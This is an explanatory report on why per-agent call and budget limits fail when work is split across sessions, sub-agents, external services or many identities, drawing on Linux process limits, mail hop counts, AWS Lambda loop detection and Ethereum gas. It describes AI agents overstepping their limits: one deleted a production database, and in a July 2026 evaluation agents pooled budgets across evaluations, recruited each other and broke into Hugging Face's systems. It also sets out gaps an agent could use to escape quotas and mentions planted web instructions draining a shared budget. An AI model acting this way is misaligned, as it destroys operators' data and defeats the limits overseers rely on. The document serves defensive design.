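In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* cites the founder's account that a single call removed both the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misunderstanding of a routine task. A limit on the number of calls would have prevented the deletion only if it had stopped the agent before that call.

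That was an accident. A hostile agent fits the formula's assumptions even less, because it can take the harmful step first, and a probability measured during ordinary work can't be used to predict what it will do. If the harm takes *m* calls, including any needed to find the target, the limit prevents it only when the agent has fewer than *m* calls available.

For accidental harm, a developer can bound the risk without assuming that calls are independent. If each of *n* calls has probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is no lower than *p* and no higher than *np*. With *p* at 0.001, the range is 0.1 to 15 percent for 150 calls, but 0.1 to 100 percent for 3,900 calls, which is too wide to be informative. Bhardwaj and colleagues encounter the same problem with pipelines of agents. If four agents each succeed 75 percent of the time, the guaranteed chance that all four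 succeed is zero unless more is known about how their failures overlap.

Call limits are most useful against harms that need many calls, but even then the developer has to compare the number of calls needed with the total for the whole tree of agents, not the limit for one agent. Suppose an attacker wants to copy 1,000 customer records, each record takes one call, and each agent is capped at 25 calls. One agent can copy at most 25 records, and a tree with a fan-out of five and a depth of one can copy at most 150. At a depth of three, the tree has enough calls to copy all the records three times over.

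## Why can a counter kept for one agent miss work that is split up?

To compare a whole tree of agents' calls with a limit, software must add those calls up. Many harnesses instead keep a separate counter for each context, which covers one agent or session and leaves out work done in any other. Even an accurate counter can therefore miss most of a job, because its limit applies only to the agent or session it counts. Similarly, a family with ten credit cards, each capped at $500, can spend $5,000 without exceeding any cap.

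Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents did. *Resource containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) described it for web servers. Operating systems at the time charged processor time and memory to a process, meaning one running program. That works when one program does one job. But answering a single web request could involve the main server program, a helper program and the operating system's own network code, while the main program was also handling hundreds of other requests. The server's owner wanted to control how much each request used, but the system didn't track usage by request.

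Banga and colleagues proposed keeping a separate account, called a resource container, for each activity. The system counts all the work done for an activity against its container, whichever program does it. By default, a new thread uses the same container as the thread that started it. The equivalent for AI agents is to count work against the job instead of the agent.

In this design, the server program could move a strand of work from one container to another, which is reasonable if the owner trusts the program. To contain an agent, the harness would have to choose which account each call counts against, because an agent that could make that choice itself would not be limited by any of the accounts.

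### Four gaps in the accounts

The count usually goes back to zero when a new session begins, as it does with each new run in OpenAI's toolkit. But files, notes and half-finished code from the last session are still there, and an agent that reads them can continue the same work, making what is really its fifty-first call when the counter reads one. Resetting the count is harmless if the new session is for an unrelated task, but the harness often can't tell whether it is.

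If a sub-agent receives a copy of its parent's allowance instead of a share of it, the two together can do more work than the parent's limit allows. The parent's own count won't show the extra work if the sub-agent works in a separate conversation and returns its output, which Dust's *Run agent* describes as the default for agents on its platform. Some tools count the work of all agents in a run together. Docker's tool, for example, has a run-wide budget that covers every agent, but a developer has to switch it on.

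Work can also move to a system that is metered separately. An agent might use one call to start a job on a build server, in a cloud database or with another company's model. That system may record the job in detail, but in its own units and on its own bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compares several ways of capping what agents spend and finds that more than one has this limit. Amazon's session cap on Bedrock, its service for running models, cannot cover spending with other providers. Khan's own budget library works only within a single program.

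The work a counter misses can happen inside the agent's own framework. In one case Khan collected, a model a framework used to observe an agent's work consumed up to two million tokens in a single call. A limit on the agent's own turns would probably not have caught this.

Finally, separately started agents can pool their results. Suppose an operator gives 1,000 agents one task each and 50 calls apiece. The operator has authorised 50,000 calls but expects no task to receive more than 50. If the agents share what they learn and turn to the same task, it could receive all 50,000. This gap differs from the others because the total may be exactly what the operator planned, in which case adding up the counters wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

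### Eighty agents, each within its limit

Suppose a retailer allows each agent 50 tool calls and assigns one to correct customer addresses. A scheduler starts eight hourly sessions in a night. In each session, the main agent starts four helpers, each with its own 50 calls. Each helper uses one call to send a batch of corrections to a database service, which then updates 500 customer records. Another department has set up an identical arrangement for the other half of the customer list, and both write to the same database.

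| What is added up | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50 | 50 calls |
| One session, including helpers | 5 × 50 | 250 calls |
| One department's night | 8 × 250 | 2,000 calls |
| Both departments | 2 × 2,000 | 4,000 calls |
| Updates made by the database service | 64 helpers × 500 | 32,000 updates |

Together, the agents can make 4,000 calls, 80 times the limit, without any counter going above 50. If the rule for correcting addresses is wrong, the retailer will find 32,000 damaged records in the morning, with all 80 agents logged as staying within their limits.

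Lowering the limit to 25 would halve the possible calls but still allow all 32,000 updates, since a helper needs only one call to send its batch. The retailer would do better to cap the number of updates in the database service, where the ledger already counts them.

### Ordinary engineering

In that example, a developer wanted fresh data every hour and another department had the same idea. Neither was trying to get round a limit. Much work is probably split unintentionally, when a program retries after a crash, a timer starts a job, or a user comes back the next morning and tells the agent to continue.

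The evidence is strongest for ordinary causes. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent software projects and kept 110 entries, of which 63 are confirmed cases of an agent exceeding its expected cost. The others are mostly gaps that the software's maintainers acknowledged and requests for budget features. Of the 110 entries, Khan assigned 27 to retry loops, 22 to failures to see what an agent was costing, and 11 to delegation across several agents. These are software faults and missing features, which require no intention by the model.

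The counts are rough. When a second person sorted the same entries by mechanism, the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The entries show that the same mistakes keep turning up in projects built by different teams, but not how often cost problems occur, because Khan chose the entries for concerning such problems.

Some developers split up work for good reasons. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Whenever an agent's session ended, a simple loop started a new one in a clean environment. The new session had no memory of earlier ones, so the agent used progress files and the shared code to work out where to resume. In two weeks, the agents produced 100,000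 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

That is about $10 a session. A cap of $20 per session might have interrupted a few long ones, but it would have allowed a total of about $40,000 over the same number of sessions, and more if the loop had kept going. The loop had no limit. Carlini mentions that it once stopped because the agent accidentally killed the program running it.

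A new user message is also becoming a less reliable sign that a new job has begun, because it may come from another agent. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, as saying that in most of its sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting." If other products are following Claude Code, harnesses that restart their counts with each user message will increasingly give an agent a new allowance when another agent prompts it.

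### Agents that press on with a task

An agent may also split work because it is trying to finish the task it was given. If its own allowance is nearly gone and another agent has plenty left, handing over the work is a sensible way to finish, as it would be for an employee going on leave. But the operator may have meant the allowance to limit the total effort spent on the task.

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. Agents that were supposed to work independently broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had been able to "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations". OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with budgets of different sizes. METR's *Brief independent investigation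 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them joined the unauthorised collaboration and about 700 took part in the attack.

METR describes a handover between two agents. One had concluded that its task was impossible to solve in the intended way. It then learned of a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and sent over its notes. Its written reasoning was that the newer agent could take over the research. The newer agent went on to direct the work of hundreds of agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* adds that the first agent's computing budget was dwindling at the time. METR's published text compares the two budgets but omits the amounts, which OpenAI had removed.

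Agents with little budget left were also useful to the group. METR found that some agents acted as recruiters, seeking these agents out and persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Such an experiment would be a poor use of a lone agent's last few calls, but it was worthwhile for the group because hundreds of other agents could use the result. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This suggests that agents who pool their budgets can be more dangerous than the combined total implies.

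Smaller individual budgets would very likely also have reduced the damage. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some agents could use far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's public products allow. Some had enough to run for several days. But running out of budget doesn't seem to have ended the main burst of activity. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR thinks some outside process probably killed them before their budgets ran out.

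The records suggest that the agents acted mainly out of persistence. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and tasks from that group made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. An agent that keeps trying to solve such a task has a use for any budget it can reach.

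### Deliberate avoidance

There is much weaker evidence that agents deliberately divide their work to do more than a limit allows. The closest case is the July handover, in which the first agent explicitly considered how much budget the second had left. But its stated aim was to get on with the task, and METR doesn't report that it set out to get around a limit. The agents did knowingly break other rules, so it would be unwise to assume that they would have respected a budget that got in their way.

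This incident supports only limited conclusions. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't catch for a while.

Counters can't show why an agent delegated its work. A main agent that starts ten helpers to save time produces the same counts as one that starts ten to obtain ten allowances. An investigator would have to look at the agent's reasoning, or test whether it delegates more when its own limit is lower. Even if it does, the result would be ambiguous, because delegating more when resources are short is often good planning.

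A count that covered the entire job would include the work whatever the agent's motive for splitting it up. The motive does matter when developers decide how much to trust a partial fix, because a capable agent with a strong reason to continue might look for another gap.

### When identities are cheap

How well a quota per user, account or agent works depends on how easily someone can become several of them. The classic treatment, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considers peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers cooperate without anyone in charge. Such a system might store copies of a file on several computers so that no single failure destroys it. If one computer can join under ten names, it may end up holding all the copies. Douceur called this a Sybil attack.

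Douceur's paper distinguishes an entity, which is an actual participant, from an identity, which is the name it presents to others. It proves that without a central trusted authority, a participant can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that Douceur considers unrealistic for a large system. All participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to check all identities at the same time. If participants accept newcomers because others vouch for them, the number of vouches required would also have to exceed the number of dishonest participants.

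Douceur's model assumes that participants know each other only through messages. It also assumes that messages from honest participants always arrive, which a real network doesn't guarantee. This makes the negative result stronger, since an attacker in a real network would have more opportunities.

With no authority to consult, the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different participants is to set a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. The puzzles can't be too hard for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as at least 50 participants. If the tests happen at different times, there is no limit to how many participants the attacker can pass as, because it can finish one test and use the same computer for the next.

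Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs five existing members to vouch for it, five dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even a single weak attacker can obtain 20 identities from 100 honest members if those members test newcomers at different times, because the attacker can approach them in groups of five. This supports OWASP's advice that agents should not validate their own delegation chains.

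If a quota allows each identity *c* calls and one participant can obtain *g* identities, that participant can make *gc* calls. With 50 calls per identity and 20 identities, the total is 1,000. If *g* has no limit, the total has no limit either, however small the developer makes *c*.

Douceur's impossibility result doesn't apply to agents inside a single harness, because his proof assumes there is no central authority and the harness acts as one. A model can request a new agent, but the harness creates it, gives it an identity and records which agent asked. This holds only while the harness is the sole source of new agents, so it fails if an agent can start programs or open accounts that the harness doesn't track.

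An authority that identifies agents is also not enough by itself. In the retailer example, the harness could identify all 80 agents correctly and still give each of them 50 calls. Douceur wanted to ensure that different names belonged to different participants, but a shared budget depends on which of those participants are working on the same job. The harness can record the job as a label when it starts an agent and pass the label to every sub-agent, much as a resource container passes from one strand of work to the next. A scheduler that starts a session has to supply the same label, or the session will look like a new job.

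Some systems depend on an authority without their designers realising it. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. Its protection against false identities therefore relied on whoever handed out the addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for a newer version of the internet protocol would have removed much of that protection. Similarly, if an agent platform sets a quota for each access key, the quota is only as strong as the rules for issuing keys, and the team that manages keys may not know that a safety limit depends on those rules.

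In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had launched all the agents and assigned their budgets, including the successor's larger one, so the incident didn't depend on false identities. Even if a central register had correctly listed every agent with its task and allowance, the successor would still have been working from another agent's notes.

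## What do quotas in operating systems, networks and blockchains show?

Ordinary programs could escape a limit by copying themselves long before AI agents could. The simplest example is a fork bomb, a program that does nothing but start copies of itself, each of which does the same. If every copy starts one more per round, there are 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. On an unprotected machine, the copies soon take up so much memory and processor time that other programs can barely run, and the user may not be able to open the tool for killing the copies.

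Each copy of a fork bomb does little on its own, so a fork bomb is a good test of whether a limit counts in the right place. Linux has three limits that might seem to stop one.

### Three Linux limits and one fork bomb

A Linux process starts another by calling `fork`, a function that requests a near-identical copy of the process from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can reject the request.

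The first limit, `RLIMIT_CPU`, caps the seconds of processor time a process can use. According to the Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)*, the limit has two levels. At the soft limit, the kernel sends a signal that ends the process by default, though a program can catch the signal and keep running. At the hard limit, the kernel kills the process. An ordinary process can lower its own hard limit but can't raise it again.

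A child process inherits these limits but not the time its parent has already used. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, the child's processor-time counters start from zero. With a limit of 60 seconds, a process can work for 59 seconds and then start a copy that has a full 60. A fork bomb needs a tiny fraction of a second per copy, so the limit does little to stop it. As the bomb grows, each copy takes longer to reach the limit because the copies share the processors. Ten thousand copies on a machine with eight processor cores would need almost 21 hours to use up 60 seconds each.

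`RLIMIT_NPROC` caps the number of processes that can exist under one user ID. (Strictly, Linux counts threads, the separate strands of execution within a process.) If the user is at the limit, `fork` fails. A child process inherits this limit too, but all the user's processes share one count, so starting a child doesn't reset it. With a limit of 500 and 60 processes already running, a fork bomb can add 440 copies before it stops growing.

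The kernel doesn't enforce this limit on the administrator's account, or on processes that hold either of two administrative privileges, so it won't stop a fork bomb that an administrator starts by mistake. The limit also does little for the user who started the bomb, though it protects other users on the machine much better. All of a user's programs share the count, so once the bomb has taken the last 440 places, that user can't start a text editor.

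The third limit, `pids.max`, applies to a control group, a set of processes that the administrator manages together. Groups can contain other groups. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* explains that a group's count includes the processes in every group below it, and that `fork` fails if the new process would exceed the limit of its own group or any group above it.

In an example from the documentation, an administrator creates a group with a limit of two and moves a command shell into it. The shell tries to start two programs at once and fails, because it takes up one of the two places itself. The administrator then moves the shell into a subgroup that has no limit of its own. The attempt fails again, because the strictest limit in the hierarchy applies.

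| Limit | What it counts | What a child gets | Main exceptions | Stops a fork bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_CPU` | Processor seconds used by one process | The same limit, with the count at zero | A program can catch the warning at the soft limit | No |
| `RLIMIT_NPROC` | Processes that now exist under one user ID | The same limit and a place in the same count | Administrators and some privileged processes | Yes, for ordinary users |
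| `pids.max` | Processes that now exist in a group and its subgroups | A place in the same count | No limit until someone sets one; an administrator can move extra processes in | Yes, once set |

The last two limits stop the fork bomb from growing but don't end it. The existing copies keep running and trying to create more, and whenever one exits, another can take its place, so somebody still has to kill them. For `pids.max`, the kernel counts refused requests, which can alert an administrator.

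Neither limit makes the other redundant. A process might ask the system's scheduler to start a program an hour later. That program would normally run outside the original group, so the group's `pids.max` would not apply to it, but it would still count towards the user's total if it ran under the same user ID. An agent's call that starts a job on a separately metered server leaves the same gap.

The kernel documentation also explains why Linux needs a process limit in addition to a memory limit. A group can easily use up the available process numbers while staying well within its memory limit, so capping one resource can do little to limit the use of another.

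### Counting hops

The usual danger in a network is a loop. Suppose one router (a machine that forwards internet traffic) sends packets of data for a certain address to a second router, and the second sends packets for that address to the first. Without some limit, they would pass the same packet back and forth forever.

Every internet packet carries a number called its time-to-live. Each router lowers the number by one before sending the packet on, and discards the packet if the number reaches zero. Despite its name, time-to-live counts steps rather than seconds. A packet that starts at 64 and gets caught in a loop between two routers is discarded after at most 64 steps.

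Mail servers count upwards instead. Each server that handles a message adds a line beginning "Received", so a looping message keeps collecting them. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for sending mail between servers, calls counting these lines an effective way to detect loops, though rarely the best one. It recommends that servers using this method reject a message only at a high count, normally at least 100.

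Real products often have lower limits. The mail server chasquid rejects a message with more than 50 such lines, as *commit 40153e3* shows, and the default in SparkPost's *mail_loop* is 20. A legitimate message can pick up quite a few lines on its way through an old university address, a mailing list and a company's spam filters. The standard's high threshold makes sense because a wrong rejection keeps somebody's mail from arriving, while eighty extra steps in a real loop do almost no harm.

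A mail server can apply a hop limit without understanding the message, so the count works the same way on an invoice, a virus and an encrypted file. Klensin places decisions about whether content is hostile outside the mail server's scope. A hop limit can therefore end a loop nobody foresaw, whatever language the message is in. But because it ignores content, it does not stop a fraudulent email that reaches its victim in three hops.

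The count also belongs to one message, so it starts again when a server replies with a new one. Two mail servers could keep sending each other failure reports, with each report failing and causing another, and no single report would ever collect 100 lines. The mail standard prevents this with a separate rule that requires failure reports to carry an empty return address and forbids servers from sending a failure report in response to any message that has one.

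Attackers have used the same gap elsewhere. *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey of attacks that flood computers with traffic, describes research in which a single packet with a forged sender makes two servers reply to each other endlessly. Each reply is a new packet with a full time-to-live, so the hop limit never stops the exchange. Two agents that reply to each other's messages in new sessions could also continue indefinitely.

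A hop limit can still allow a very large number of requests if servers copy them. An earlier survey, *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense* (2015), describes "fork loops", in which misconfigured internet telephone servers pass requests around and multiply them. If every server turned one request into two, a limit of 20 hops would permit more than a million requests at the last hop. A limit on delegation depth has the same weakness if nothing caps how many agents each agent can delegate to.

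Loop detection also depends on other mail servers leaving the lines in place. SparkPost warns that switching off such lines makes its loop detection less accurate, but some sites have a reason to do so because the lines can reveal the names of internal machines. A comment in chasquid's code describes its check as "not infallible" but good enough for most "accidental looping". That seems about right, since a misconfigured server rarely deletes the lines, although a hostile one can.

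### AWS Lambda's count of 16

AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service, runs short pieces of code called functions in response to events, such as a new message arriving in a queue. If a programmer accidentally has a function write its results to that same queue, each result triggers another run, and the customer pays for every run.

On July 13, 2023, AWS introduced a check for recursive loops in Lambda, described in *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* (AWS, 2023). Each event carries hidden tracking data, including a count, and Amazon's programming library updates that data when a function sends the event on to another supported service. After about 16 runs in one chain of events, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer.

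The count includes only runs in the same chain of triggers, so a popular function can handle a million unrelated orders without coming near 16. A function that triggers itself reaches 16 quickly, even if each run happens on a different machine and keeps no data from the previous one. This is probably the most useful of the hop limits for agents, since a harness could pass such a count along with a job's label, even into a new session.

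At first, Lambda's loop check recognised loops through two messaging services, SQS and SNS. It now also recognises loops through the storage service S3 and custom channels in the event service EventBridge, as well as loops made up only of Lambda functions. It can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and it works only if the function uses a recent enough version of the library. In August 2026 AWS (2026) extended the check to all its commercial regions. For loops the check misses, AWS recommends alarms on spending and on unusual numbers of runs.

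Some loops are deliberate. A function might fetch one page of a long list and then queue a request for the next, and Lambda would stop it at around page 16. AWS lets customers switch off the check for such a function, but this also removes its protection against accidental loops.

Blocking a run doesn't delete the message. If the message came from a queue, Lambda keeps retrying and blocking it until it reaches the queue's retry limit. An email alert can take up to three and a half hours to reach the customer.

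A threshold of 16 limits the length of each chain but not the total number of runs. A faulty function that writes two messages each time it runs could run 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535 times before every branch reached 16, if each message carries its own count, as the design implies.

### Gas, a budget that passes from caller to callee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. It also runs small programs, called smart contracts, which can hold and pay out its currency, ether. Each of these computers must rerun a contract to check its result, so a contract stuck in a loop would stall all of them.

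Ethereum limits how much computation a transaction can use by charging for it in units called gas. Each basic operation has a price in gas, and the sender states how much gas the transaction may use and pays for that much in advance. If the gas runs out, execution stops, the network reverses the transaction's changes, and the sender loses the gas.

Contracts can call other contracts, and the caller sets how much of its gas to pass on. Suppose a contract with 1,000,000 gas gives 600,000 to a second contract, which uses 150,000 and finishes. The remaining 450,000 returns to the first contract, which now has 850,000, minus the gas used to make the call itself. The second contract can call a third in the same way, but only with gas from its own 600,000.

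The total is therefore fixed before the first contract starts. A contract can call any number of others, and they can call more in turn, but together they can't use more than the 1,000,000. If sub-agents' calls in the earlier three-level tree counted against their parent agent's 25, as they do with gas in contracts, the whole tree would be limited to 25 calls instead of 3,900.

However, a fixed total works well only if the price of each operation reflects the work it takes. In the autumn of 2016, attackers slowed Ethereum down with operations that cost little gas but took computers a long time to carry out, even though every transaction stayed within its budget. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) responded with an emergency upgrade that brought the prices closer to the work involved. The upgrade followed *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016), a proposal by Ethereum's co-founder, and raised the price of a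 call from 40 gas to 700.

Gas costs have needed attention ever since. That upgrade raised the cost of reading a stored value from 50 gas to 200, and *EIP-1884* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals) argued for another increase based on measurements of how long each operation took. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) collects more than a dozen further gas proposals for a later upgrade. An agent budget that counts reading a file the same as deleting a database has a much bigger problem with how it weights actions.

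### How the depth limit became a weapon

Ethereum originally had a second limit. Contracts could call one another to a depth of 1,024, and any call beyond that failed. The limit was meant to protect the computers that run the contracts, since each unfinished call takes up memory.

However, the limit applied to the whole chain of calls, so whoever started the chain controlled how many calls were left for the contracts later in it. *Devcon1 and contract security*, published on swende.se, gives an early description of the resulting attack. The attacker's contract calls itself until the chain has almost reached the limit, then calls the victim's contract. The victim's code runs normally until it tries to make a call of its own, which fails.

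Reitwiessner (2016), in *Smart Contract Security*, describes how an attacker could exploit this in an auction. When someone makes a higher bid, the auction contract refunds the previous bidder and records the new leader. The attacker first makes a chain of 1,023 nested calls and then bids, so the refund would go one call too deep and fails. The contract doesn't check whether the refund worked, so it still records the attacker as the highest bidder, and the previous bidder loses their money.

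Hacking Distributed's *Scanning Live Ethereum Contracts for the "Unchecked-Send" Bug* (2016) describes a lottery contract that can lose a winner's prize in the same way, because earlier code in the transaction has used up the available call depth. Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2020) cites an estimate that about 1,500 contracts already in use had this weakness, and mentions several successful attacks.

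The programmers were wrong to ignore a failed payment, but the depth limit gave an attacker one more way to make the payment fail at a chosen moment.

Checking whether a refund succeeded was not enough. If the auction cancels the new bid whenever a refund fails, the leading bidder can bid through a contract that always rejects refunds, and nobody can outbid it. Reitwiessner's solution was to record each refund and let the bidder collect it separately. Even then, the contract has to set the amount owed to zero before it pays, because the recipient's code runs during the payment and could request a second payment.

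### Passing on at most 63/64

EIP-150 dealt with the depth attack by letting gas do the work of the depth limit. A contract can no longer hand over all its remaining gas. If it has *g* left after paying for the call, it can pass on at most

*g* − ⌊*g*/64⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In other words, it keeps one 64th. Starting from 1,000,000 gas and ignoring the price of the calls for a moment, the first contract keeps 15,625 and passes on 984,375. The second keeps 15,380 and passes on 968,995. The third keeps 15,140 and passes on 953,855.

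| Depth | Most gas that can arrive there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 984,375 |
| 2 | 968,995 |
| 3 | 953,855 |
| 10 | about 854,000 |
| 44 | about 500,000 |
| 100 | about 207,000 |
| 300 | about 8,900 |

The loss is barely noticeable at first, but it compounds. To reach depth 1,023 with 100,000 gas left, an attacker would have to start with almost a trillion. According to Bitslog, an Ethereum transaction could use at most 12.5 million gas when the article was published.

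The price of each call brings the end closer. Let a call cost *c*. A contract with *g* gas can then give the next one at most (63/64)(*g* − *c*), if rounding is ignored. Adding 63*c* to that amount gives exactly (63/64)(*g* + 63*c*), so the quantity *g* + 63*c* shrinks by one 64th at every level. No further call is possible once *g* falls below *c*, which is when that quantity falls below 64*c*. Starting from *g*₀, the greatest depth is therefore about

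1 + log((*g*₀ + 63*c*)/(64*c*)) / log(64/63).

With a million gas and EIP-150's price of 700 gas per call, the formula gives a maximum depth of about 200 levels. Buterin estimated that the practical maximum under EIP-150's rule would be about 340. *EIP-7686* uses the same formula with a price of 100 and gets 537 levels, which corresponds to a transaction with 30 million gas.

So how deep calls can go in practice depends on gas charges and budgets. MegaETH, a faster blockchain built on Ethereum's design, plans for up to 10 billion gas in a block. According to MegaETH's *Gas Forwarding*, Ethereum's fraction would leave enough gas deep in a chain of calls to make attacks possible again, so contracts on MegaETH can pass on only 98 percent of their remaining gas. At a depth of 500, this cuts the gas that could arrive from about 3.8 million to about 410,000, before subtracting the gas used by the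 calls themselves.

Ethereum never removed the limit of 1,024, but gas runs out before calls reach it. The limit is still in the code of Reth, a widely used Ethereum program, as the constant *CALL_STACK_LIMIT*. *Deprecated/Historical*, a page from the contract auditing firm ConsenSys Diligence, lists the depth attack among those that no longer work.

### The costs of the new rule

The rule creates a problem of its own, because a contract can now pass on less gas than it asked to. If it asks to give a callee 63,000 gas but has only 50,000 left, the callee gets 49,219 and may run out before it finishes. A later Ethereum Improvement Proposal would make a call fail at once if the caller has less than 64/63 of the amount it wants to pass on.

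An attacker can exploit the shortfall. *Inner Call Out Of Gas Attack* explains that the inner call can run out of gas while the outer contract uses its reserved 64th to carry on. If a contract forwards a customer's order and then marks it as done, someone who supplies slightly too little gas can make the order fail and still have it marked as done, unless the contract checks for this. The unchecked refund has the same flaw, except that the call runs out of depth instead of gas.

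Honest users also need extra gas. As the table shows, half the gas is out of reach at depth 44, so a transaction that does its work there has to start with about twice as much gas as it will use. The sender gets the rest back but has to supply it up front. Bitslog, whose author worked on the rival platform RSK, argues that this makes the required amount hard to estimate, and that Ethereum's main programming language had already begun warning about unchecked payments. RSK kept a plain depth limit of 400 instead.

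The objection is reasonable for new contracts but much weaker for the 1,500 or so already in use, because a contract's author usually can't change it after release.

Bitslog also thinks the main reason for the rule was performance. Some versions of the Ethereum software kept a separate list of pending changes for each unfinished call, and had to search all of these lists to look up a balance. By Bitslog's calculation, a transaction with 8 million gas could once have forced more than 300 million searches. After EIP-150 the worst case was under half a million, partly because looking up a balance now used 20 times as much gas. On this account, limiting depth mattered as much for performance as for the safety of contracts.

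### What agent developers can take from this

In many agent frameworks, each sub-agent's turn count starts from zero, just as each new process's CPU time does under `RLIMIT_CPU`. Experience with fork bombs suggests counting each agent towards the limit of every group above it, as `pids.max` does for processes, so that moving work into a subgroup doesn't avoid those limits.

But `pids.max` counts only what exists now, so, like any cap on how many agents can run at once, it doesn't limit the total created over time. To limit that, a developer needs something closer to gas, where whatever a sub-agent uses is deducted from its parent's allowance and is never restored.

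The strongest of these limits also sit outside the program they restrict. The kernel keeps the count, and an ordinary process can't reset it. Lambda's check relies partly on a library inside the customer's own function, and the mail count relies on other people's servers. Both work well against mistakes. But if the count is part of the message that starts the next agent, a hostile agent writing that message could leave it out. The harness should attach the count instead, and the agent shouldn't run with administrator rights, which on Linux would exempt it from the process limit.

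Ethereum's history shows that whoever uses up an allowance isn't necessarily the one who suffers when it runs out. If a tree of agents shares one budget, instructions planted on a web page could get a research agent to waste calls until none are left for the step that records a payment or cancels a temporary password. If the harness returns the refusal of that call as ordinary text and the main agent carries on, the job can end like the auction, with the new state recorded and the refund missing.

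Reserving part of the quota for the parent helps. A 64th is too small a share for agents, since a 64th of 25 calls rounds down to zero. Ethereum Improvement Proposals include a later design for calls in which the caller keeps a 64th or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. A fixed minimum would suit agents better. For instance, a developer could reserve three calls that only the first agent can use, and only for cleaning up.

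### Staying within quota while doing harm

Linux process limits, hop counts and Lambda's check all protect availability by keeping a machine, a network or a bank account from being exhausted. This kind of harm grows with the number of processes, hops or calls, as a runaway agent's bill does. But even when a group is limited to one process, that process can delete every file its user is allowed to delete. Linux controls deletion separately, through file permissions.

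A week after Reitwiessner's post, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum smart contracts. The attacker used the flaw the post had warned about, in which a recipient requests payment again before the contract has recorded the first one. Each of the attacker's transactions stayed within its gas limit, as any completed transaction must.

When a contract runs out of gas, Ethereum can also undo the contract's actions, because they were all changes to a shared record. An agent that reaches its limit may already have sent three of five emails, and it can't undo those.

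One small gas limit did protect money, however. The ordinary way of sending ether gives the recipient's code only about 2,300 gas. Changing a stored value or sending ether onwards takes more than that, so the recipient can do little except note that the payment arrived. Reitwiessner points out that this made one of the flawed refund contracts safe in practice, while a version that passed on more gas was open to attack. A limit on agents' tool calls can't block dangerous actions this way as long as every call counts as one, because making a payment then uses no more of the limit than reading a file.

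## What do records of deployed agents show?

Khan's catalogue of cost overruns draws on public issue trackers, where users report bugs, and covers 2023 to April 2026. It contains 63 confirmed overruns and 47 supporting entries. In 28 of the supporting entries, a maintainer acknowledged that the software had no working budget control. Another 14 are users' requests for one, and 5 are borderline.

### How Khan found and sorted the reports

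Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a reported issue about runaway cost. Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The catalogue kept only entries with a stated loss or jump in token use, a description of the specific fault, or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem.

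A second person, who had no part in building the catalogue, labelled the entries again without seeing the original labels. There were four labels: a bug that the developers had fixed, a bug they hadn't, a maintainer's statement about the problem, and a feature request. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If both had handed out labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 35 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

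κ = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.837.

That is high, but it doesn't directly support the figure of 63, because the raters scored the four labels and not the split into 63 confirmed overruns and 47 others. Khan describes that split as an editorial grouping, which nobody can reproduce by filtering the published labels. The two bug labels cover 82 of the 110 entries. The raters also had the most trouble telling feature requests from unfixed bugs, since an issue titled "Can we control X?" could be either.

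Khan also sorted the entries by what went wrong.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| No clear view of what the agent is costing | 22 | 9 |
| Growth in the text sent with each call | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No overall budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
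| Images and other media that inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

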